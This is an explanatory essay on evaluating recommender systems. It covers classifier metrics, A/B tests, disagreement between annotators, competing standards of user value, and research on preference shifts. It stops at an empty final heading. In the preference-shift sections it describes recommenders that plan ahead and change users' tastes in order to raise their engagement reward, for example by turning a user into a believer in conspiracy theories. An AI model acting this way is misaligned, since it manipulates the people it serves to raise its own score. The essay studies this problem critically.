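# Why recommender systems are harder to evaluate than classifiers

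## How classifiers are tested and why recommenders do not fit the test

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Most large websites run one. *Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Resnick and colleagues, 2016) cites Netflix's report that at least 75% of the company's downloads and rentals came from recommendations. A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category, for example an email to "spam" or "not spam". The standard way to measure how good a classifier is is to compare its answers with answers already known to be correct, called the ground truth. The equivalent for a recommender would be a record of whether each recommendation was good for the person who received it, and companies do not have one.

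### Scoring a spam filter

Suppose people have read 1,000 emails and marked 100 as spam. A filter then checks the same emails and flags 110.

| | Spam | Ordinary mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Filter lets it through | 10 | 880 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the spam that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, here 90 out of 110, or 82%. Evaluators report both because either one alone is easy to inflate. A filter that flagged every message would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 10%. The overall share of correct answers, 97%, is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

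Anyone who holds the 1,000 marked emails can run a rival filter on them and see which one does better.

### How a feed is ranked

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and the accompanying description (X, 2026) shows the usual sequence. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A model then uses the user's past activity to estimate the probability of 15 different actions for each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results. It then sorts the posts by their totals, with a deduction when the same author appears repeatedly.

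In an invented example, a company gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. Post P has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so its score is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. Post Q has chances of 10%, 6% and 0.4%, so it scores 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.20 and ranks below P. If the company doubles the weight on replies to 10, P scores 0.35 and Q scores 0.50, so Q ranks first even though the predictions have not changed. The real weights are hard to find. X's January 2026 release did not appear to include them, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a note from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

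Meta describes much the same steps for Facebook's feed, with thousands of input signals and more than 100 prediction models. A few of those models predict whether users would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time", but most predict engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform can record, such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Ordering items mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them is called engagement-based ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, says that most large platforms work this way. Instagram and Twitter switched to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Many services previously used a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Researchers still use that feed as a baseline.

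### A video app with two rankings

A hypothetical video app orders videos by ranking A. Its engineers have built ranking B, which gives more weight to predicted watch time, and the company has to decide whether to switch.

A video site could begin testing a new recommender with offline evaluation, which uses data already in the logs to estimate how the recommender would perform, without showing its recommendations to anyone. Engineers might hide some of last month's views and check whether the recommender would have ranked those videos near the top. Researchers adopted this procedure from classification, and the Netflix Prize made it famous. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million customer ratings and offered a million dollars for the first algorithm to predict a held-back set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own algorithm did. More than 5,000 teams registered, and Netflix awarded the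 prize in 2009. Jannach and colleagues object that such a contest is about predicting the past, and that even a perfect prediction of how someone would rate an item is not enough to decide whether to recommend it.

The company could also run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to A or B and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the ranking. If users on A watch an average of 40 minutes a day after two weeks and users on B watch 44, the 4-minute gap estimates the average effect, the mean difference in an outcome that a change causes across all users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experiments platforms use for launch decisions typically last one or two weeks and track measures such as clicks and the number of items shown. Over longer periods, companies also look at retention, meaning whether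 users are still using the service after a set time. On these measures, B looks like an improvement.

Maya and Tom, two of the app's users, each watch 50 minutes a day under B and would watch 30 under A. Maya spends the extra 20 minutes on guitar lessons she had been trying to find for months, and she is delighted. Tom watches his extra 20 minutes after midnight, so he sleeps less, and most mornings he wishes he had put the phone down. Their watch-time figures are identical, and both raise B's average. That average does not show the fraction harmed, which is the share of users who do worse under B than they would have done under A.

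### Four assumptions behind the spam test

The filter's 90% and 82% are informative partly because spam is defined independently of the filter. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* defines it by the act of blindly mass-mailing an unsolicited message, whatever the message contains, so whether a message is spam is settled before any filter runs. But before anyone can judge whether Tom's late-night videos were good recommendations, someone has to choose a standard of user value (how good a recommendation is for the person who receives it), and Tom's viewing, his own opinion and his sleep would not all lead to the same judgment.

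Much research ignores that choice. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, criticise their field for treating behaviour as truth and preference as a stable ground truth. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes a similar criticism of click-through rates and related metrics. Treating behaviour as proof of value is close to circular. If watching a video counts as proof that the video was valuable, a ranking built to increase watching will nearly always pass the test.

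The spam test also needs an answer for every case. People marked all 1,000 emails, including the 890 that the filter let through. The video app has Tom's reactions only to the videos it showed him, perhaps a few dozen out of millions. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) point out in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* that the public datasets researchers use to compare recommenders have the same gap.

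Recommendations change what people choose, whereas a spam filter that wrongly flags a friend's letter does not turn it into spam. *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2022) holds that recommendations have this effect in principle, whether or not a system meets its goals. It adds that on services built around recommendations, such as YouTube and Netflix, they produce a large part of the recorded activity. When B offers Tom short clips at midnight and he watches them, the log gains evidence that he likes short clips at midnight. A model trained on that log will offer him more. An evaluator who scores B against Tom's later behaviour is therefore scoring it partly against behaviour that B caused.

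The last assumption is that the correct answer is the same for every user. One set of labelled emails works, at least roughly, for every mailbox. Videos can't be labelled this way, because the guitar lesson that pleased Maya is clutter to Tom. Jannach and colleagues give the example of a Michelin-starred restaurant that most of its diners would rate five out of five, but that a traveller on a small budget would be annoyed to see recommended. Even for one person, the correct label depends on the moment and on what else is in the list. A restaurant with ordinary food and a fine terrace over the harbour is a good suggestion in summer and a poor one in winter, and a second Harry Potter film adds little to a list that already has one.

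### Clicks and contested labels

The contrast is less clean than the spam example makes it look, for two reasons.

Engineers can test a good part of a recommender as strictly as a spam filter. Predicting whether a user will click on an item is a classification problem, and the log records whether the user clicked on each item shown. If a model gives a 10% chance of a click on each of 1,000 occasions, users should click about 100 times. If they click 300 times, the estimate was badly off. Different users click on different items, but engineers can check the predictions against the log without a theory of what is good for anyone.

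The difficulty starts when a company treats a click as a measure of value. Meta concedes that no single prediction perfectly measures whether a post is valuable to someone. For example, Facebook's models predict whether a user will react to a post with "love" or "angry", among other reactions, and the company uses a predicted "angry" to rank the post lower. Both predictions could be equally accurate, but Facebook counts one against the post because of a judgement about what users are better off seeing, which an accuracy test cannot assess.

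Some classifiers also lack agreed answers to be scored against. Even whether an email is spam depends partly on the recipient. The first versions of Microsoft's spam filter adapted to each user's mail, according to *Heckerthoughts* (2023), a memoir by one of the developers. Engineers call email "gray" when some recipients want it and others regard it as junk. *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) mentions a model that used recipients' feedback to recognise up to 40% more of the spam in gray email.

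The problem is much larger for toxic speech. The usual practice is to ask several people about each comment and treat the majority verdict as the ground truth. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied the disagreement this hides, using 1.8 million comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people. In about 100,000 instances, the same person had rated the same comment more than once, which let the researchers estimate how often raters contradict themselves. They removed that noise statistically, then compared a classifier's decisions with each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority verdict.

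ROC AUC is roughly the chance that a classifier scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a popular design had an ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual opinions, and its recall fell from 83% to 50%. A hypothetical classifier that matched the majority on every comment would have scored only 0.734 against individual opinions, so almost all of the shortfall came from disagreement between people, which better engineering could not have removed. When the task was to identify a word's meaning in a sentence, such as whether "java" means coffee or the programming language, the hypothetical classifier's accuracy was still 99.7%.

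The problem persists with newer models. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labelled for sexism, each by three native speakers of the dialect. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the data differed from the majority label on 30–45% of the comments that divided the annotators and on 9–23% of the rest. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the smaller models had similar overall scores, 0.80 and 0.77 out of 1, but made quite different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress that all three annotators had labelled as not sexist, while the smaller models missed sexism that was implied or politely phrased. A platform that chose between them by overall score would not know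 whose comments it would remove. Each dialect had only three annotators, so a different three would probably change the exact rate of disagreement.

Figures for disagreement can also overstate how much annotators really differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement. But when annotators reviewed their differences in the *ToxiREX* dataset (2026), many turned out to be slips or answers that both sides accepted as correct. Before the review, the annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Afterwards, agreement was at least 72% on every question. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to ambiguous texts and badly designed tasks as well as to the annotators' own values. Clearer instructions can reduce some of it.

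So a toxicity classifier is hard to evaluate for some of the same reasons as a recommender, and the difference between them is partly one of degree, though it is large in practice. A researcher who distrusts the label on a comment can show the comment to twenty more people, including people from the group it insults, whether the classifier removed it or left it up. Twenty more people could say what they thought of the videos Tom watched, but not whether he was better off watching them than going to sleep.

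## Choosing a standard for what is good for a user

To judge whether Tom was better off watching videos after midnight than sleeping, an evaluator could use what he chooses, which economists call his revealed preference, or what he says he wants, his stated preference. They could also ask what he would endorse on reflection, measure his well-being (how his life or mood is going), or score the feed against a list of values that some group has agreed on.

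These standards can disagree about the same person, as some invented figures for Tom show.

| Standard | What the evaluator records | A | B | Better for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he chooses | Minutes watched per day | 30 | 50 | B |
| What he says he wants | Average rating out of 5, given just after each video | 3.4 | 3.9 | B |
| What he endorses on reflection | Share of the week's viewing he is glad of on Sunday | 70% | 45% | A |
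| Well-being | Life satisfaction out of 10 | 7.0 | 6.6 | A |
| Agreed list of values | Entertainment and physical health, each out of 10 | 6 and 7 | 8 and 4 | Depends on the weights |

A scores 13 and B scores 12 if entertainment and physical health count equally, but B leads 20 to 19 if entertainment counts double. Maya, who spent her extra time on guitar lessons, would probably do better under B in every row, so an evaluator would also have to decide how to weigh her gain against Tom's loss.

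### What users choose

Platforms already record users' choices, and this behavioural data exceeds what surveys or paid raters can supply by many orders of magnitude, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a synthesis by researchers from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. Relying on choices also has a moral appeal, because the evaluator doesn't have to claim to know better than the user. When someone picks between two songs they know well, the evaluator has little reason to second-guess them.

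Other choices are much harder to interpret. Suppose a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) lists several explanations. The user may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it, or found it eye-catching but a waste of time. They may have watched it out of hatred, or not watched at all because their spouse was talking to them. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown borrows the underlying argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that observing choices is not enough to infer what people want. For example, someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

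The error can also differ between groups of users. Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, a measure based on time spent will overstate their satisfaction. People also sometimes act against their own wishes. In an experiment that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them for weeks.

### What users say they want

Asking people what they will like works surprisingly well for some purposes. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to compare members' guesses about how they would rate a film with the site's predictions. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the machine signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter, but adding the signals to the guess helped little.

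That comparison is somewhat unfair to the recommender. Most of the rated films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for the member, so the selection probably already reflected much of its information about the member's taste. Most members also ignored the prompts, and the members who were surest of their guesses were somewhat too optimistic. More fundamentally, the outcome was itself a rating, so the study is good evidence that people can predict what they will say about a film, but it does not test whether what they say reflects what is good for them.

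Ratings also depend on the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the available reference points and the time since the person used the item (*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, 2023). Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities were the same. Careful survey design can reduce such effects.

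The standard of stated preference doesn't help when a person sincerely asks for something harmful. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos. Even if the platform can infer the disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people who have it, refusing to show them is a mistake by this standard.

### What users would endorse on reflection

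The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Tom's want for another clip at midnight is a first-order desire, and his wish that he didn't want it is a second-order one. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she would rather be a painter.

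On this standard, a recommendation is good if it serves the wants that the user endorses. This explains what is wrong with Tom's late nights without relying on anyone else's opinion of short videos. But the log does not contain second-order desires, so a recommender that served them could hardly avoid asking users about them, as Brown accepts. Asking may partly create the answer, since the lawyer may not discover that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

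People can also reflect carefully but start from a false premise. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative, so she limits contact with her relatives. In fact, the system showed her the posts because of the London neighbourhood she lives in. Farah fully endorses her decision, but she might not have made it if she had known why she was seeing the posts. Brown's remedy is to give users explanations of their recommendations.

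### Measured well-being

Survey scales of well-being can detect harms that a user never connects with the app. If Tom sleeps badly and becomes irritable, his life-satisfaction score may fall even though he rates every video highly. According to Stray and colleagues, governments and researchers historically measured well-being through objective proxies such as employment and crime. More recent measures also include how strongly people agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent".

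Data on long-term well-being are expensive to collect. An evaluator has to survey many people over months and include a comparison group, because jobs, illness and the weather also affect mood. Stray and colleagues report that most studies of social media and well-being were not designed to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of posting and sharing. They regard long-term well-being as a major open problem for the field, and there is little agreement even on how to define it.

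A higher well-being score is also not always what a person has most reason to want. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Their reported well-being rose and their political polarisation fell, but they consumed less news. Someone with family in a war zone might reasonably prefer to stay informed even if the news made them miserable. The choice of scale also matters. Brown imagines Rosa, who is often in a bad mood but finds deep purpose in working with autistic children, and Jamal, a cheerful banker who occasionally suspects that his work is pointless. A mood scale would rank Jamal first, but a scale of meaning in life would probably rank Rosa first.

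### A list of values agreed through a process

None of these standards covers everything that people might want from a recommender. A user may not notice that a news feed is inaccurate, and a company that measures only listeners' satisfaction overlooks the musicians whose songs its system rarely recommends. A list of values can include both accuracy and musicians' interests.

Stray and colleagues began with four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC study of users, a collection of well-being metrics and a process for ethical design from the engineering body IEEE. They then held a workshop for members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of about 100 organisations, and about 40 people attended. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were in the United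 States. To offset this, the researchers added sources such as the feminist ethic of care and African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. They merged and edited the results into 32 entries.

| Theme | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness, control, agency |
| Well-being | Connection, mental health, personal growth, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy, freedom of expression, fairness, accountability |
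| Public discourse | Accuracy, diversity, knowledge, civic engagement |
| Safety | Safety and security |
| Societal values | Labour, tradition, environmental sustainability |

Stray and colleagues present the list as a reasonably broad starting point and do not claim that it is universal. They describe conflicts between entries, such as privacy against usefulness when a platform could infer that a user has a disease and direct them to early help. But they give the entries no weights and leave open which should take priority, so the video app can use the list to decide what to look at but not to rank A against B.

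It can also produce a bad result for an individual. Someone who opens an app to unwind after work may get varied political commentary because a committee valued diversity. People usually hope that such variety increases tolerance, but the authors describe the evidence as mixed.

### From a value to a number

An engineer can't add "diversity" to a ranking formula until someone decides how to calculate it. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news platform that wants its users to understand several political viewpoints. Staff write a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from multiple perspectives. They use the answers to train a model that can score any list of articles, and add the score to the ranking formula. If tests show that engagement falls, the platform's teams negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it. The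 platform is optimising a prediction of what raters would say about a list, which is only an indirect measure of whether users understand those viewpoints.

A good metric has to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Researchers check validity by asking whether the metric covers all the relevant parts of the concept, agrees with accepted measures and adds anything to them. Stray and colleagues also require legitimacy: the people affected can accept how the company arrived at the metric. They therefore hold that two metrics with practically identical results may not be interchangeable. They mention a project in which representatives of the groups involved helped design the ranking for a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks.

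The data can come from behaviour, surveys or human annotation. Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, has editors rate each story for importance, public-service value and lifespan. Many companies ask a small sample of users a survey question and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Stray and colleagues consider this promising if the company keeps checking the predictions against real answers. Any metric can lose its meaning once important decisions depend on it, as exam results do when teachers teach to the test.

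### A standard fixed in advance: benefit minus cost

An evaluator can also define benefit on normative grounds and write the definition down before looking at any data. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* does this for suggestions about where to go. It defines the net utility of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there, plus a random term for everything the model leaves out.

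Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to a user and a nearby café is worth 5, but the trip subtracts 6 from the restaurant's value and 1 from the café's. A recommender that ranked places only by how well they matched the user's tastes would suggest the restaurant, even though its net utility is 2 and the café's is 4.

The paper proposes two tests for a recommendation. The first allows a recommendation only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. The restaurant might pass this test. The second limits expected regret, where regret is the gap between the suggested option and the best one available, which is 2 for the restaurant. If expected regret exceeds a set tolerance, the system must suggest something else or make no suggestion. The paper describes this as a comparison with what the user would have picked alone, but the formula uses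 the best of all the options. This makes the test stricter, because people often miss the best option.

The researchers tried both tests in a simulated city with 250 travellers over 60 days. Mean net utility per trip was 0.052 with no recommender and 0.089 with an ordinary one. The regret test raised it to 0.242 and resulted in no suggestion 45% of the time. A recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences reached 0.377, so the regret test closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and this one (two-thirds according to the paper's text, but its own figures do not support that). The ordinary recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than having no recommender, and the regret test reduced this to 31.3%. The recommender with perfect knowledge still left 27.8% worse off, partly because it ignored traffic congestion.

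These results show that the tests can work if net utility is the right standard. The simulation scores its travellers by net utility too, so the results can't show whether that standard is right. The formula for net utility assumes that travel only reduces utility, so it would undervalue a scenic drive to an average café. The system still needs feedback from people, because it estimates the benefit of each activity from likes and satisfaction scores.

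### Tastes that the feed itself changes

Recommendations can change a user's tastes, so the evaluator must also choose which tastes to judge by. Suppose a user rates chess videos 3 out of 5 and gossip videos 2. After three months on a gossip feed, the same user would rate gossip 5 and still rate chess 3. A chess feed would have left both ratings unchanged. The chess feed is better by the user's original tastes (3 to 2), but the gossip feed is better by the tastes the user has after each feed (5 to 3). The user's ratings are sincere throughout, so better surveys would not settle which feed is better.

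*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and tries to maximize its total reward. The function that assigns rewards is normally fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ (theta), which stands for whatever affects the person's evaluations at the time, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

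The total to maximise is then the sum, over all steps t, of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), the reward that a person with tastes θ assigns when action a_t moves the world from state s_t to state s_t+1. It is hard to decide which θ to use. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of tastes that the person could come to have. The chess example is ambiguous because the first tastes favour chess at every step and the later tastes favour gossip.

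The paper compares eight ways of choosing a standard. The table applies each one to the chess example, assuming that each feed runs for a year and that, without a recommender, the user would keep their original tastes and watch equal amounts of chess and gossip.

| Rule | How it scores a feed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By the first tastes throughout | Chess, 3 to 2 |
| Final reward | By the tastes the feed leaves behind | Gossip, 5 to 3 |
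| Real-time reward | Each month by that month's tastes | Gossip, 51 to 36 over the year |
| Natural shifts | By the tastes the user would have had without the system | Chess, 3 to 2 |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but only for feeds that leave tastes as they would have been | Chess; gossip is ruled out |
| Myopic | By the next recommendation alone | Chess, 3 to 2 |
| Privileged | By one set of tastes that the evaluator declares correct | Depends on the declaration |
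| ParetoUD | Must do at least as well as no recommender by every set of tastes | Neither |

### Earlier tastes, later tastes or each moment's

Judging a system by a user's initial preferences can reinforce harmful ones, though it seems to protect the user from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot that has learned his current preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a user's preferences stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into the life of a poet, which he then hates. It keeps encouraging him because he wanted that life at the start.

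Judging by users' final tastes avoids both of these outcomes, but it lets the system raise its score by changing those tastes. A gossip feed scores better the more it converts its users to gossip, regardless of their original objections.

Scoring each moment by the preferences the user has at that time can reward a system for changing those preferences, even though this standard seems fairer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time use roughly this standard. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he is shown scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each one after that scores +100. The total over three steps is +100, and a system that plans that far ahead will convert him. In the chess example, the chess feed leads by 12 to 11 after four months, but the gossip feed leads by 16 to 15 after five.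 Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases where a change of taste is permanent. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which attracts users now but makes them distrust its recommendations later. A longer horizon would have revealed this loss of trust.

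### Comparison with what would have happened anyway

People's tastes change even without a recommender, so an evaluator could judge a recommender against the tastes its users would have developed without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make this practical. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how tastes would develop under a recommender that hasn't been deployed. They use the tastes a user would develop under random recommendations as a proxy for the "natural" course of that user's tastes.

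They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true tastes they could observe. They compared myopic recommenders with ones that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise longer-term engagement. Some versions were also trained to score well when judged by the users' initial and natural tastes, which the paper describes as penalising shifts in those tastes. The figures are total scores, and higher is better.

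| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty ranked first by current tastes and last by the other two standards. Adding the penalty reversed these rankings. Systems can be expected to do well on measures they were trained on, and the researchers built the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting tastes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often real recommenders do this. It does show that an evaluator who looked only at current engagement could pick the recommender that was worst by both of the other standards.

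What would have happened to a user without a feed is a questionable standard for what is good for them. A random feed may not estimate it well, because a random feed also influences people and is not much like having no feed. Even a perfect estimate might describe a bad outcome, and a rule that forbids any departure from it would also forbid improvements.

### Requiring agreement between all the tastes

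Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD rule (UD is short for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a recommender only if it does at least as well as having no recommender, judged by every set of tastes the user has had or might come to have. If several recommenders qualify, the rule discards any that another matches on every set of tastes and beats on at least one.

In the chess example, an equal mix of chess and gossip is worth 2.5 by the first tastes and 4 by the later ones. More chess lowers the value by the later tastes, and more gossip lowers it by the first, so only the equal mix, which the user would have watched anyway, passes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing will often be the best choice under the rule, and suggest that builders should then reconsider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran see this as a reason to look for a different approach, because they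 think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

Their own proposal is to maximise an estimate of the user's well-being within limits on how the system may change them. One limit is on conflict between the user's short-term wants and deeper commitments, and another is on how far the user, looking back at the end, would reject what happened. The second limit is weak because it relies on the user's final tastes, and a user whose tastes the system has thoroughly changed will look back with approval. The proposal therefore depends on its other safeguards, including limits on manipulation. It is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to decide how strict each limit should be.

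### The objection that all learning changes tastes

If the chess example used classical music instead of gossip, with every number the same, many people would be pleased that the user's rating rose from 2 to 5. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, showing that a different story with identical mathematics can make the system's influence look desirable. The ratings alone therefore cannot show whether a change of taste harmed the user, and a rule that penalises all such changes would also penalise a music teacher for helping students enjoy classical music.

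Recommendations can also help people learn about themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". An evaluator who judged those suggestions by her earlier tastes might have counted some of them as errors.

One reply is that such people discover what they wanted all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes models in which a person has fixed underlying preferences and gradually learns what they are. An evaluator could use the person's fully informed preferences as the standard, rather than their first or latest ratings. But the paper adds that these models leave out genuine changes of value, where someone who was already well informed comes to care about different things.

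Even for discovery, what the feed has shown matters. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that people learn their preferences when their experience is varied enough. If the things they try always come together, they can't tell which one they liked, and a pleasant surprise from one may raise their opinion of another that they already overrated. For example, if every gossip video has the same funny presenter, the user's rating of 5 may be for the presenter. The evaluator could show gossip by other people, and some good chess videos, before asking the user again.

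A changed answer may also be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on moral judgements that shift over time, argues for giving more weight to recent answers when people have really revised their views, and for using methods that resist noise when their answers merely fluctuate. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing why the answers changed, which a series of ratings does not show.

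The evaluator could ask users in advance which changes in their tastes they would welcome. Someone might want to acquire a taste for opera but hate to get hooked on gossip. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly represent such wishes, because it scores outcomes under each set of tastes, not the move from one set to another. Adding these wishes would let the evaluator count the chess player's initial objection to the gossip feed without ruling out every other change in taste. But users could still veto changes that they may not yet understand, and House might not have known to ask for such changes before seeing Netflix's suggestions.

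## Checking whether engagement tracks what users value

Whichever standard evaluators choose, they will rarely have measured it for every user, but they will have everyone's engagement data. If engagement reliably rose and fell with user value, those data would be enough. The video app's evaluators could conclude from the extra 4 minutes a day that ranking B is better, without asking Tom about his mornings.

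### The case for engagement

Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms value engagement mainly as a means to retention, and would give up a good deal of it for more daily users. In experiments, ranking feeds by engagement instead of chronologically typically raises the number of daily users by 1–9% over the long run and time spent by 10–99%. The public evidence is better for time than for retention. When Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test, the fall was 3% after ten days and still growing. Neither test's reported results include the effect on daily users.

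Retention is a more convincing sign of value than a click, because people deciding whether to come back already know what the items were like. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Retention also rose in most of Facebook's experiments with ranking posts lower if their headlines exaggerated or withheld information. Cunningham compares ranking by immediate appeal to selling apples by their looks, which would leave shoppers with attractive but bland fruit.

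Abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often attract engagement and keep users coming back. Platforms that surveyed their users about such posts were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. Engagement, retention and stated preference may all favor such posts, so the objection to them has to rest on something else, such as harm to the people they attack.

Newer evidence from Pinterest also links engagement to retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that "successful sessions", the company's measure of visits that lead to meaningful activity, correlate with weekly users and with the number of days people are active. The p-value is below 0.01, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not show how strong it is. The correlation may exist because keen users both have more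 successful sessions and visit more often.

Choices are probably most informative about what users value when they cost money. A shopper who buys a sofa gives up a measurable amount, while someone who watches another free video gives up only time and may not notice how much. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a field experiment that estimated how much shoppers gained from personalised rankings compared with a uniform list of bestsellers. The gains were substantial but unevenly spread.

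### What Netflix's researchers measured

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds. They built a statistical model of how two million users chose each day between about 7,000 titles and watching nothing. Using this model, they predicted that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

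Netflix did not switch its users to these systems. The researchers checked the model with an experiment that randomly increased or decreased the share of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

The study also gives some reason to think that viewers don't simply watch whatever they are shown. When Netflix recommends a title to a user, that user is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't see the recommendation. About 51% of that difference arises because Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it. Another 42% arises because the recommendation has a larger effect on those people than on others, and only 7% comes from the effect it would have on anyone.

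The model counts a title once someone has watched it for a set number of minutes, whether or not they were glad they did. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, say that engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. They also expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to consumers. But they decline to make precise claims about user value, because their model does not separate the different ways a recommendation might lead to viewing. For example, a recommendation could add an hour of viewing by saving someone twenty minutes of searching or by tempting them to stay up late.

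### An impulsive self and a reflective self

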